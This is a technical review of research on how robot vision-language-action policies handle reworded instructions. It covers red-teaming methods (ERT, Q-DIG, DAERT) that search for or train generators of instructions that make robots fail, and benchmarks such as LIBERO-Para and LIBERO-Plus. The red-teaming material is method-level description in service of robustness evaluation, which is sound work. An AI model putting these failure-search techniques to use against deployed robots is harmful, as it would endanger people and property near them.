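Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings failed. The design implies that the robot tried each instruction only once. If so, the lack of a pattern is unsurprising, because a failure caused by the can's position would look the same as one caused by the wording.

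They also showed that 3D-Diffuser could knock objects off the table, even when following harmless instructions.

### Searching for borderline wordings

A search that rewards failure alone will favour instructions that don't describe the task, since those fail most reliably. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, changed the reward to deal with this. If the robot succeeds on a wording with probability $p$, their method, Q-DIG, gives the wording a score of

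$$J = p(1-p)$$

The score is highest when $p$ is one half, and zero when the robot always succeeds or always fails. If a wording sometimes works, the robot is at least able to follow it. To keep the results varied, Q-DIG stores the best wording it has found in each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words or step-by-step instructions. A VLM then rewrites stored wordings to produce new ones.

Srikanth and colleagues compared simple rephrasings, ERT and Q-DIG on LIBERO-Goal, where a policy has to use the instruction to know what to do. These are the results for policies trained only on the original instructions:

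| Instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Simple rephrasings | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| ERT | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost 6 to 7 points under simple rephrasing and 29 to 35 under the searched wordings. An average over simple rephrasings would make these two policies look fairly robust. GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model, lost 49 points under simple rephrasing alone, so its weakness shows up without a search. Each figure for simple rephrasing comes from only two wordings per task, though each wording had 50 trials.

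In a separate study, 40 people ranked instructions from the three methods by how human they sounded. Q-DIG came first, with an average rank of 1.67, followed by simple rephrasing at 2.10 and ERT at 2.24. This supports the idea that ERT tends to produce sentences people wouldn't use, although the ranking doesn't show whether the instructions kept their original meaning.

Srikanth and colleagues also had a physical robot push a Coke can, using the original instruction and four wordings from Q-DIG. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the original instruction and in 0, 8, 5 and 10 of 10 with the new ones, so not every wording the search produced lowered the success rate.

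### Training a model to find failures

ERT and Q-DIG both prompt an existing model. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a generator, rewarding it when its instruction makes the robot fail in simulation. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce a generator that repeats a few tricks that work. To avoid this, the paper's method, DAERT, bases its training on the value of a uniform policy, which picks every option with equal probability. Roughly, a partly written instruction scores well if many of its possible continuations would make the robot fail, not just the best one. The generator therefore keeps many different ways to finish a sentence.

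Tong and colleagues tested π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and OpenVLA, and report that DAERT cut the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%. This is the largest drop of any of these searches, but the instructions came from a generator trained to cause failure, so the result is weak evidence of how often the robot would fail for ordinary users.

The generator may also add requirements. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, a catalogue entry on the work, lists a rewording of "Put the milk in the basket" which adds that the robot must orient the carton correctly and avoid disturbing other objects. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a paraphrase. But the intended outcome is still the original one, unlike with the CALVIN instruction to open the drawer, so a robot that obeyed the rewording would pass the simulator's check.

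## LIBERO-Para: 4,092 paraphrases of ten instructions

ERT and the other searches often changed several parts of a sentence at once, so a failure didn't show which change had caused it. In LIBERO-Para, released in March 2026, Kim and colleagues vary the wording of the object and the wording of the action separately, and then both together. They use the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, where the picture alone doesn't identify the task. The scene, the robot and the success check stay the same for every wording, so only the wording can explain a large drop in success.

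### Building the paraphrases

Kim and colleagues change an object's name in three ways: they add a word ("kitchen stove"), use a common synonym, or use a looser substitute that fits the context ("cooking surface"). They change the action in ten ways. Three affect single words (an added adverb, a common synonym for the verb, a looser substitute for it), two rearrange the sentence, and five turn the command into an indirect request. The indirect requests follow Susan Ervin-Tripp's 1976 classification of English directives. This gives 43 types of paraphrase, of which 3 change only the object, 10 change only the action and 30 combine the two.

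Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google LLM, wrote the paraphrases in stages. It reworded objects and actions separately, checked the results for meaning and naturalness, merged the ones that passed, and checked again. The checking prompt allows "cupboard" for "cabinet" but not "dish", which could mean either the plate or the bowl in the scene. Kim and colleagues then reviewed the sentences by hand. Each type has 74 to 100 paraphrases, and each original instruction has 386 to 423.

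This even spread makes the types easy to compare, but it doesn't match the mix in ordinary speech. Of the 4,092 paraphrases, 72% change both the object and the action, 52% replace an object's name, and 47% are indirect requests. The overall success rate therefore doesn't predict how often a robot would fail for a typical user.

### Do people accept the paraphrases?

Kim and colleagues showed 15 people a random sample of 205 pairs, each an original instruction with one of its paraphrases. The annotators, who ranged from robotics researchers to non-experts, judged whether both sentences would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene. A majority accepted 204 of the 205 pairs, and at least 12 of the 15 accepted 183. Doubts about the other 22 mostly concerned indirect requests.

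This is much better evidence than an LLM's similarity score, the only evidence Wu and colleagues had for their object rewordings. If the sample is representative, a majority of annotators would reject at most about 3% of the whole benchmark (95% confidence).

Even under the stricter threshold, invalid paraphrases would leave most of the drop in performance unexplained. If the 11% of paraphrases with weaker support were all invalid and a policy failed on every one of them, it would lose about 11 points. The drops in the results range from 22.8 to 51.9 points.

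However, the annotators saw the original instruction next to the paraphrase. The robot has to work out the task from the paraphrase alone, which is harder than agreeing that "The stove surface is now clear for the bowl" could mean "Put the bowl on the stove."

### Results for seven configurations

Kim and colleagues tested five VLAs, two of them in two versions, for a total of seven configurations. Three of the models are new to this report: Xiaomi-Robotics-0, from the electronics company Xiaomi; X-VLA, a smaller model pretrained on data from several kinds of robot; and VLA-Adapter, which had no robot training before its fine-tuning on LIBERO. The team ran every paraphrase five times on each configuration, about 143,000 episodes in total.

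| Configuration | Parameters | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 billion | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 7.5 billion | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 7.5 billion | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
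| π0.5 with frozen VLM | 3.3 billion | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 billion | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

Six of the seven configurations have success rates within 3 points of each other on the original instructions, but their rates spread over 30 points on paraphrases. Even the most robust, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, fails 24.0% of the time on paraphrases, compared with 1.2% on the original instructions.

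Size alone doesn't explain the differences. OpenVLA-OFT has eight times as many parameters as X-VLA but does only slightly better on paraphrases. Pretraining on robot data may matter, since the two best configurations had a lot of it and VLA-Adapter had none, but the models also differ in their VLMs, action modules and fine-tuning.

The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT allow a cleaner comparison. One was trained on only the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and the other on all forty tasks from the four LIBERO suites. The thirty extra tasks changed the drop by less than a point, so a greater variety of tasks didn't help. But they included no new wordings of the original ten instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether more varied language would help. Kim and colleagues chose not to train on paraphrases because sentences written by an LLM might overlap with those in the benchmark.

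Freezing π0.5's VLM and training only the action module did not make the policy more robust to paraphrases. The frozen version lost half of its successes when the instruction was a paraphrase, compared with 27% for the standard version. Freezing could have helped by preserving what the VLM had learned about language from the web, which fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences might damage.

This shows that an intact VLM isn't enough, perhaps because the action module had still learned from the features of only forty sentences. Damage to the VLM could still be one cause, because the frozen version was a worse policy even with the original instructions, succeeding on only 78.6% of episodes.

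### Renaming the object

Replacing an object's name hurt performance more than any other kind of change. The table below compares paraphrases that keep the name (with or without an added word such as "kitchen") with those that replace it. Both groups include every way of wording the action.

| Configuration | Name kept | Name replaced | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.4% | 63.8% | 25.6 | 29% |
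| π0.5 | 88.5% | 56.0% | 32.5 | 37% |
| π0.5 with frozen VLM | 50.0% | 30.2% | 19.8 | 40% |
| X-VLA | 80.2% | 46.1% | 34.1 | 43% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48.3 | 54% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 90.4% | 39.4% | 51.0 | 56% |
| VLA-Adapter | 66.2% | 29.1% | 37.1 | 56% |

Kim and colleagues summarise these as drops of 19.8 to 51.0 points. The 19.8-point figure is misleading because it belongs to π0.5 with the frozen VLM, whose success rate was already low before the instructions were paraphrased. Its relative drop is slightly larger than that of the standard π0.5.

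OpenVLA-OFT shows the dependence on names most clearly. When the object kept its name, the version trained on LIBERO-Goal succeeded in 90.0% of episodes, only 8 points below its rate on the original instructions, even though the action wording in this group ranges from verb synonyms to hints. When the name changed, it failed in most episodes. One would expect this pattern from a policy that relies on a few familiar nouns and largely ignores the rest of the sentence.

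VLA-Adapter fits that description less well, because rewording the rest of the instruction also hurt it badly, as renaming the object did. It lost 32 points even when the object kept its name, more than Xiaomi-Robotics-0 lost on the whole benchmark.

Changing only the object's name, as in "turn on the range", lowers success less than the table's average drop of 35 points. For this kind of paraphrase, Kim and colleagues list success rates of 70.3% and 71.8%, which appear to be averages over the seven configurations. The corresponding average on the original instructions is 95.0%, so a new name alone lowers success by about 24 points. The drop is probably smaller because the verb and the rest of the sentence can still indicate the right task. When the action wording changes too, the policy may have no familiar words left to identify the task.

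Unfamiliar names seem to explain the failures better than ambiguous ones do. Some replacements are loose. For example, one paraphrase asks for "the cheese spread in the vessel", and one of the generating prompts suggests "cup" as a synonym for "bowl". If looseness were the main problem, the contextual substitutes should do much worse than the common synonyms. But the two groups are within about 7 points of each other for every configuration, and the contextual substitutes did better for OpenVLA-OFT trained on four suites. The comparison is rough because some of the "common" synonyms are loose too.

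Kim and colleagues offer two reasons why an object's name matters so much. First, each object in a tabletop scene allows only a few actions, so once a policy has found the stove, turning it on is a likely choice. Second, the training sentences use only one name for each object.

The choice of tasks probably adds to the asymmetry. Six of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions begin with "put", so the instructions differ mostly in their nouns. In a set of tasks with one object and many actions, such as opening, closing, lifting and turning a jar, verb synonyms might hurt performance more than object synonyms.

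### Indirect requests

Success also fell as the instruction became less explicit about the action. These figures are averages over the seven configurations:

| Wording of the action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.7% |
| Added adverb ("Carefully ...") | 70.1% |
| Common synonym for the verb | 66.5% |
| Contextual substitute for the verb | 64.7% |
| Polite request ("Could you ...?") | 64.2% |
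| Subordinate clause ("After picking up the bowl, ...") | 62.7% |
| Statement of need ("I need ...") | 58.6% |
| Steps joined in sequence ("Find the cabinet, then ...") | 57.3% |
| Request for permission ("May I have ...?") | 57.3% |
| Hint ("The drawer is still closed") | 48.4% |
| Question ("Is the bowl still on the counter?") | 48.1% |

Kim and colleagues label the 82.7% as the success rate for the original instruction, but success on the original instruction averages 95.0%. The 82.7% seems to include sentences that reword the object and leave the action unchanged. The other rows also include reworded objects, so the table shows what each action wording adds to the effect of rewording objects, not its effect alone. When the only change is an added adverb, for example, the success rate is 90.8%.

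Politeness alone does little harm. "Could you turn on the stove?" keeps the verb and the noun, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did almost as well on this type (87%) as on sentences with an added adverb (88%). Questions and hints do the most harm because they usually leave out the action. The lowest average among the 43 types, 30.4%, comes from hints that also use a synonym for the object, such as "The storage unit's middle compartment is currently shut."

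Such a sentence may not be a paraphrase. "The middle drawer is still closed" doesn't literally ask for anything, and someone who hears "Is the range hot yet?" might reasonably answer "no" and leave the stove alone. A robot that acted on every such remark could be annoying or even dangerous.

But removing the questions and hints barely changes the overall results, because they make up only 19% of the benchmark. Without them, success rates on paraphrases would rise from 76% to about 80% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, from 65% to about 66% for OpenVLA-OFT (trained on LIBERO-Goal), and from 46% to about 50% for VLA-Adapter. So the objection applies to the 30.4% figure, but not to the finding that policies fail on ordinary paraphrases.

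### PRIDE: weighting success by distance

A plain success rate counts success on "Carefully turn on the stove" the same as success on "Is the range hot yet?" Kim and colleagues therefore propose a second score, PRIDE (Paraphrase Robustness Index in Robotic Instructional DEviation), which combines two measures of similarity and gives more credit for success on paraphrases further from the original instruction.

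Keyword similarity compares the content words, which are the words that carry the meaning, such as "turn" and "stove". For each content word $k_i$ in the original, a program finds the most similar content word $k'_j$ in the paraphrase, using vectors that represent word meanings, and averages the results over the $n$ words:

$$S_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \,\mathrm{sim}(k_i, k'_j)$$

Adding "carefully" doesn't lower this score, because every word in the original still has an exact match.

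Structural similarity compares grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that shows which word depends on which. The program then counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one tree into the other, called the tree edit distance (TED), and divides it by the combined size of the trees:

$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T, T')}{|T| + |T'|}$$

The distance between the original and the paraphrase is

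$$D = \alpha(1 - S_K) + (1 - \alpha)(1 - S_T)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, keywords and structure count equally. For three paraphrases of "Turn on the stove", the values are:

| Paraphrase | Keyword distance, $1-S_K$ | Structural distance, $1-S_T$ | Distance, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carefully turn on the stove" | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| "Turn on the range" | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| "Is the range hot yet?" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

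The 0.11 is one inserted word divided by nine, the combined length of the two sentences. The 0.38 is surprisingly high, because replacing "stove" with "range" leaves the grammar unchanged, and such synonyms have an average structural distance of only 0.05. The value is consistent with three edits divided by eight, the combined size of two four-word trees. The parser probably treated "on the range" as a location, as in "home on the range". Without that apparent error, the overall distance would be about 0.17 instead of 0.36, so values for single sentences may be unreliable.

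PRIDE is then the success rate weighted by distance. With $s_i = 1$ if the robot succeeds on paraphrase $i$ and 0 if it fails,

$$\text{PRIDE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i D_i s_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds on the first two sentences in the table and fails on the third. Its success rate is 67%, but its PRIDE score is $100 \times (0.06 + 0.36)/(0.06 + 0.36 + 0.65) \approx 39$.

The weighting lowered the score of every configuration:

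| Configuration | PRIDE | Success rate on paraphrases | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 69.2 | 76.0% | 8.9% |
| π0.5 | 65.4 | 71.4% | 8.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 58.8 | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 56.3 | 63.7% | 11.6% |
| X-VLA | 52.7 | 62.1% | 15.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 36.1 | 46.3% | 22.0% |
| π0.5 with frozen VLM | 32.0 | 39.1% | 18.2% |

The relative difference shows how much a policy's successes depend on the easier paraphrases. VLA-Adapter's depend on them the most, so it succeeds less often on hard wordings than a policy whose 46.3% success rate is spread evenly over easy and hard ones. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA have nearly equal success rates, but their PRIDE scores differ a little more.

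Kim and colleagues call this difference "overestimation". That is too strong, since a success rate correctly reports the share of episodes that succeeded. PRIDE will be lower than the success rate whenever success falls with distance, because

$$\frac{\text{PRIDE}}{100} = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D, s)}{\bar{D}}$$

where bars denote averages over the paraphrases. Success did fall with distance for all seven configurations. Across paraphrase types, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.67 to −0.88.

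PRIDE also leaves the ranking of the seven configurations unchanged. It weights each paraphrase by its distance from the original sentence, not by how often people use it, so "Is the range hot yet?" counts about eleven times as much as "Carefully turn on the stove." Someone choosing a robot could well want the second sentence to count more.

PRIDE's distance does have an advantage over standard measures of text similarity. METEOR, a measure developed for machine translation, gives a distance of 0.01 both to "Carefully open the middle drawer of the cabinet", which has a listed success rate of 90.8%, and to "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer", which has a listed rate of 80.2%. PRIDE gives them distances of 0.03 and 0.25, respectively.

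Changing $\alpha$ also shows what a policy is sensitive to. Raising it gives keywords more weight. Every configuration then scores lower, and the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT fall fastest. When keywords make up at least 90% of the weight, X-VLA overtakes the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four suites. This agrees with OpenVLA-OFT's large losses when objects are renamed.

### Wrong task or clumsy movement?

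A robot can fail because it attempts the wrong task, or because it attempts the right one and drops the bottle. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each failed episode with its usual path in successful ones. They did this separately for each policy and task:

1. Take all successful episodes, reduce each gripper path to 50 points in space, and average them.
2. Measure how far every episode's path is from this average with dynamic time warping, a method that matches up two paths even if the robot moved along them at different speeds.
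3. Set the threshold at the largest distance found in any successful episode.
4. Count a failure within the threshold as an execution failure and one beyond it as a planning failure.

The method works here because the demonstrations of each LIBERO-Goal task follow nearly the same route, so successful paths stay close together. In a task with several good routes, the average path might not resemble any of them.

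Planning failures made up 79.5% to 95.5% of all failures. As a rough check on this result, the last column below shows how many execution failures to expect if a policy that attempts the right task after a paraphrase completes it as reliably as it does with the original instruction.

| Configuration | Planning failures | Execution failures | Planning share of failures | Expected execution failures |
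|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 33.7% | 1.6% | 95.5% | 1.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 22.2% | 1.8% | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| VLA-Adapter | 49.5% | 4.2% | 92.2% | 0.8% |
| π0.5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 91.6% | 1.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | 33.0% | 3.3% | 90.9% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 32.7% | 5.2% | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| π0.5 with frozen VLM | 48.4% | 12.5% | 79.5% | 10.7% |

(All columns except the planning share are percentages of all episodes.)

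For most configurations, the measured and expected execution failures are close. The clearest example is π0.5 with the frozen VLM. It often fails even with the original instruction, and the path test correctly finds many more execution failures for it than for the others. VLA-Adapter and X-VLA have more execution failures than expected, so paraphrases may also make their movements somewhat less precise, but this accounts for only a few points of their drops.

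The test has a serious limit, which is that a path far from the usual one doesn't show which object the robot chose. The robot might have reached for the wrong object, picked up the right bowl and carried it to the wrong place, or hovered without touching anything. These failures need different fixes. Kim and colleagues interpret them as poor object grounding. The effect of using new names for objects supports that interpretation, but the paths alone are not enough to establish it. Comparing each failed path with the usual paths for the other nine tasks would show whether the robot was carrying out one of those tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi have since scored object choice separately for GR00T N1.7.

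A distance measured over the whole path also doesn't show when the robot went wrong. Kim and colleagues describe the failed paths as different "from the outset", but a robot that first reaches for the right handle, misses it and then wanders could also exceed the threshold. They repeated the classification with stricter thresholds and still found mostly planning failures. A stricter threshold can only move failures from the execution group to the planning group, so planning failures had to remain the majority.

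### Ten tasks in one simulator

Each configuration's success rate on paraphrases comes from 20,460 episodes. The failures aren't independent, because the ten instructions name just seven objects and the same few synonyms recur in hundreds of paraphrases. The usual formula for the standard error assumes independence, so its result of about 0.3 points understates the uncertainty. A benchmark with different objects could give quite different rates.

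The policies had also learned these tasks from ten to forty fixed sentences, the situation in which they are most likely to depend on exact wording. LIBERO-Para therefore tests the effect of rewording after narrow fine-tuning. It doesn't show how the same pretrained models would respond after training on more varied instructions.

In simulation, researchers can repeat the same scene with thousands of different sentences, which helps them find the cause of a drop. Simulation is less useful for predicting the size of the drop elsewhere. Kim and colleagues note that physical robots face different images, physics and sensor noise, and they didn't test whether the same weaknesses appear in physical robots.

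Other researchers have obtained similar results. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 46.8% for VLA-Adapter and 73.6% for π0.5, compared with the original 46.3% and 71.4%. Several later policies score higher than any of the seven. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) lists success rates from 51.2% to 82.2% for a group of open models. Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, report 81.1% for a policy whose language component they trained on paraphrases, though they ran each test sentence only once.

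## LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO: policies that succeed without using the words

In LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, some scenes reveal the task, so a policy can score well on paraphrased instructions without using the words. Control instructions, such as an empty instruction or a request for another task, help detect this. The later LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs the instruction to identify the task.

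### LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on the four LIBERO suites under seven kinds of change. Six affect the camera, lighting, objects and other physical conditions. For the seventh, an LLM rewrote the instructions in three ways, shown here for "Push the plate to the front of the stove":

- It added irrelevant context: "Before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove."
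- It replaced names with descriptions, so that the plate became "the flat surface used for holding food".
- It changed the reasoning needed: "Make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove."

Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, less than any other change except new backgrounds. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies tend to ignore instructions completely, but their results for individual suites support a narrower claim. The table separates LIBERO-Goal from the other three suites. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. UniVLA, NORA and WorldVLA are separate VLAs.

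| Policy | Original instructions, all suites | Rewritten: Spatial, Object and Long | Rewritten: Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 97.6% | 93.2% | 47.6% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 89.3% | 45.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 89.1% | 53.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 79.0% | 47.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 78.2% | 45.6% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.0% | 47.3% |
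| π0 | 94.2% | 65.9% | 39.3% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% |

(The third column is recomputed from the suite results. Fei and colleagues removed test cases that most policies solved, which makes the last two columns slightly low.)

Rewriting the instructions barely affects the best policies in the first three suites, but in LIBERO-Goal they fail about half the time. Only 410 of the 1,537 rewritten instructions belong to LIBERO-Goal, so the overall average mostly reflects scenes where the policy doesn't need the words.

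OpenVLA doesn't fit the claim, because it lost most of its successes in every suite. A policy that doesn't need the instruction may still be disrupted by an unfamiliar one.

Fei and colleagues thought it unlikely that the policies match a few keywords, because replacing names with descriptions had almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT's overall score. That argument is weak for LIBERO-Goal, where rewriting had a large effect and LIBERO-Para later found a strong dependence on object names. Fei and colleagues' 2026 CVPR abstract no longer includes the claim about ignored instructions.

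LIBERO-Plus then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes and wordings. The model's success rate with rewritten instructions rose from 81.0% to 85.8% overall and from 47.6% to 55.1% in LIBERO-Goal.

### Removing the instruction

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success in the Object suite hardly changed. They report a significant drop only in the Long suite, which they attribute to longer tasks depending more on the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran the same test and found the large drop in LIBERO-Goal instead. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT are shown here beside the rewriting results from LIBERO-Plus:

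| Suite | Original | Rewritten | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Long | 94.5% | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 53.2% | 10.0% |

Fang and colleagues' version is more plausible because it matches the pattern Lian and colleagues found in their policy trained without instructions. Fei and colleagues may have mixed up two suite labels.

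In the first three suites, OpenVLA-OFT does about as well with no instruction as with a rewritten one, so its 87.0% success rate in the Long suite isn't evidence that it is robust to rewording. A rewritten instruction clearly helps only in LIBERO-Goal, where success rises from 10.0% with no instruction to 53.2%.

A low score without an instruction is harder to interpret. π0 fell to 28.0% in Spatial, 26.8% in Object and 15.6% in Long, although the picture is enough to identify the task in all three. An empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, so it may disrupt even a policy that never learned what the words mean.

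Fei and colleagues also changed the target object in both the instruction and the success check, using scenes from the Object suite. Success fell to nearly zero, and in almost all the episodes they examined, the robot carried out the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

### LIBERO-PRO

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movement and still grasped the bottle. The paper illustrates this with only one task and gives no success rates for nonsense instructions. The task comes from the Object suite, where the picture alone is enough to identify the task.

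They also measured success with paraphrases. Their project page, *LIBERO PRO Webpage*, lists these averages, which appear to be for LIBERO-Goal:

| Policy | Original | Paraphrase | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| π0 | 92% | 93% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 97% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues call this kind of stability illusory and attribute it to overfitting. Ignoring the words could explain the salad-dressing result but not these averages, because a policy that did so would score about 10% on LIBERO-Goal even with the original instructions.

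LIBERO-PRO's paraphrase scores are also hard to reconcile with other tests. π0 scored 39.3% on LIBERO-Plus's rewritten Goal instructions, and π0.5 scored 71.4% on LIBERO-Para. LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases may have been much closer to the training sentences, or a software error may have kept the new wording from reaching the policy. The LIBERO-PRO paper's introduction also contradicts its table by describing severe sensitivity to minimal paraphrasing.

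### ACT and π0.5 in Colosseum V2

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared a paraphrased instruction with three controls: no instruction, an instruction for another task, and random English words. Their simulator has 16 tasks for one robot arm and 12 for two arms. They trained two kinds of policy, π0.5 and ACT, on 100 demonstrations per task. ACT is a much smaller policy without pretraining, to which they added CLIP's encoding of the instruction. Each policy attempted every task 200 times per condition.

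Paraphrasing changed ACT's average success by less than 1 point, and the three control instructions had almost no effect either. Morgan and colleagues suspect ACT ignores the instruction. The result with the wrong-task instruction strongly supports this, because a policy that followed the words would have stopped doing the original task.

π0.5 did react to the words. With two arms, its success rate changed as follows relative to the original instructions:

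| Instruction | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −63.6% |
| None | −72.2% |
| Another task | −87.8% |
| Random words | −91.2% |

Morgan and colleagues interpret this as a steady decline the further the instruction moves from the training language. But a robot told to do another task should stop doing the original one, so a drop in that row isn't a weakness, and the ideal change is −100%. The worrying result is that paraphrasing the instruction did almost as much harm as removing it.

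The paper also gives a change of −24.0% for the same two-armed policy under paraphrase. This is probably a drop in percentage points averaged over only the tasks with an original success rate of at least 10%, the rule Morgan and colleagues give for their chart of average changes. It can't be an average drop in percentage points over all twelve tasks, because the average success rate on the original instructions was only 12.6%. The −63.6% is explicitly a relative change.

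If both figures cover roughly the same tasks, the average original success rate on those tasks was about 24.0/0.636, or 38%. About four tasks at 38% and eight near zero would give the overall average of 12.6%, so the two figures are compatible, but they may depend on only about four tasks.

Morgan and colleagues also compared simulation with a physical robot. They trained ACT on five one-armed tasks and ran 20 trials of each task under seven conditions. Success rates in simulation accounted for about half of the variation in physical success rates ($R^2 = 0.49$). The effects of the changes, relative to the unchanged condition, differed between simulation and the physical robot by 12.3 percentage points on average. The only language condition was an empty instruction, and ACT seems to ignore language, so this comparison doesn't show whether paraphrase results carry over to physical robots.

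### How many tasks a scene allows

Suppose a scene allows $k$ tasks, and a policy that ignores the instruction completes task $j$ with probability $q_j$. These probabilities are the same for every instruction. If each episode completes at most one task, the average success rate over the $k$ instructions is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 10% of the time when ten tasks share a scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, but up to 100% of the time when each scene has only one task. Lian and colleagues found that policies can infer the task from the scene outside LIBERO too. On 24 tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

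Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, use this ceiling to argue for testing several tasks in each scene. They kept the starting scenes of three LIBERO suites and wrote instructions for 59 new tasks, checking that each was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the forty original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% on the new ones:

| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | π0.5's success rate |
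|---|---|---|
| Object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| Place to put it | 13 | 0.0% |
| Description of which bowl to take | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action (open a drawer) | 3 | 31.7% |

The 0.0% is 0 successes in 260 episodes. Twelve of the thirteen tasks use scenes from LIBERO-Spatial, where every original instruction is to put the bowl on the plate. The new instruction often differs from a familiar one only in the destination.

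Yet π0.5 can't be ignoring language altogether, because a policy that always did the original task would fail all 59 new ones. In the three drawer tasks, it opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 episodes, the top drawer in 6 and the bottom drawer in none. "Open the middle drawer" is a complete LIBERO-Goal instruction, and "open the top drawer" is part of another. With so few tasks, this is only suggestive, but it fits Hou and Zhao's view that π0.5 succeeds when a new instruction resembles one from training.

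Fine-tuning on the new tasks helped only when the training set contained few tasks. π0.5's success rate on one new task rose from 3.75% to 90% after training on that task alone, but a policy with only one task doesn't need the instruction. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%. When Hou and Zhao trained on those five and all forty original tasks, success on the five was only 4%. The 28% and 4% rates each come from 50 episodes.

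### Checking which task the robot did

A robot can fail a new instruction because it ignored the words or because it lacks the skill. Fang and colleagues separated these by also counting how often the robot did the original task. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives 50 new instructions in LIBERO scenes, some of them with objects absent from fine-tuning. "Named object" below is the one in the new instruction, and "usual object" is the one from the original task:

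| Policy | Touched named object | Touched usual object | Completed new task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always did the task it had learned in the scene, whatever the instruction. π0.5 touched the named object in nearly a third of episodes but completed the new task in only 13.2%, so lack of skill also contributed to its failures.

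When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from a set of these scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots could therefore do some of these tasks, but the familiar object had drawn them away.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one each for the left and right cups. The robot reached for the correct cup in 20% of trials when told to take the left one and 30% when told to take the right one.

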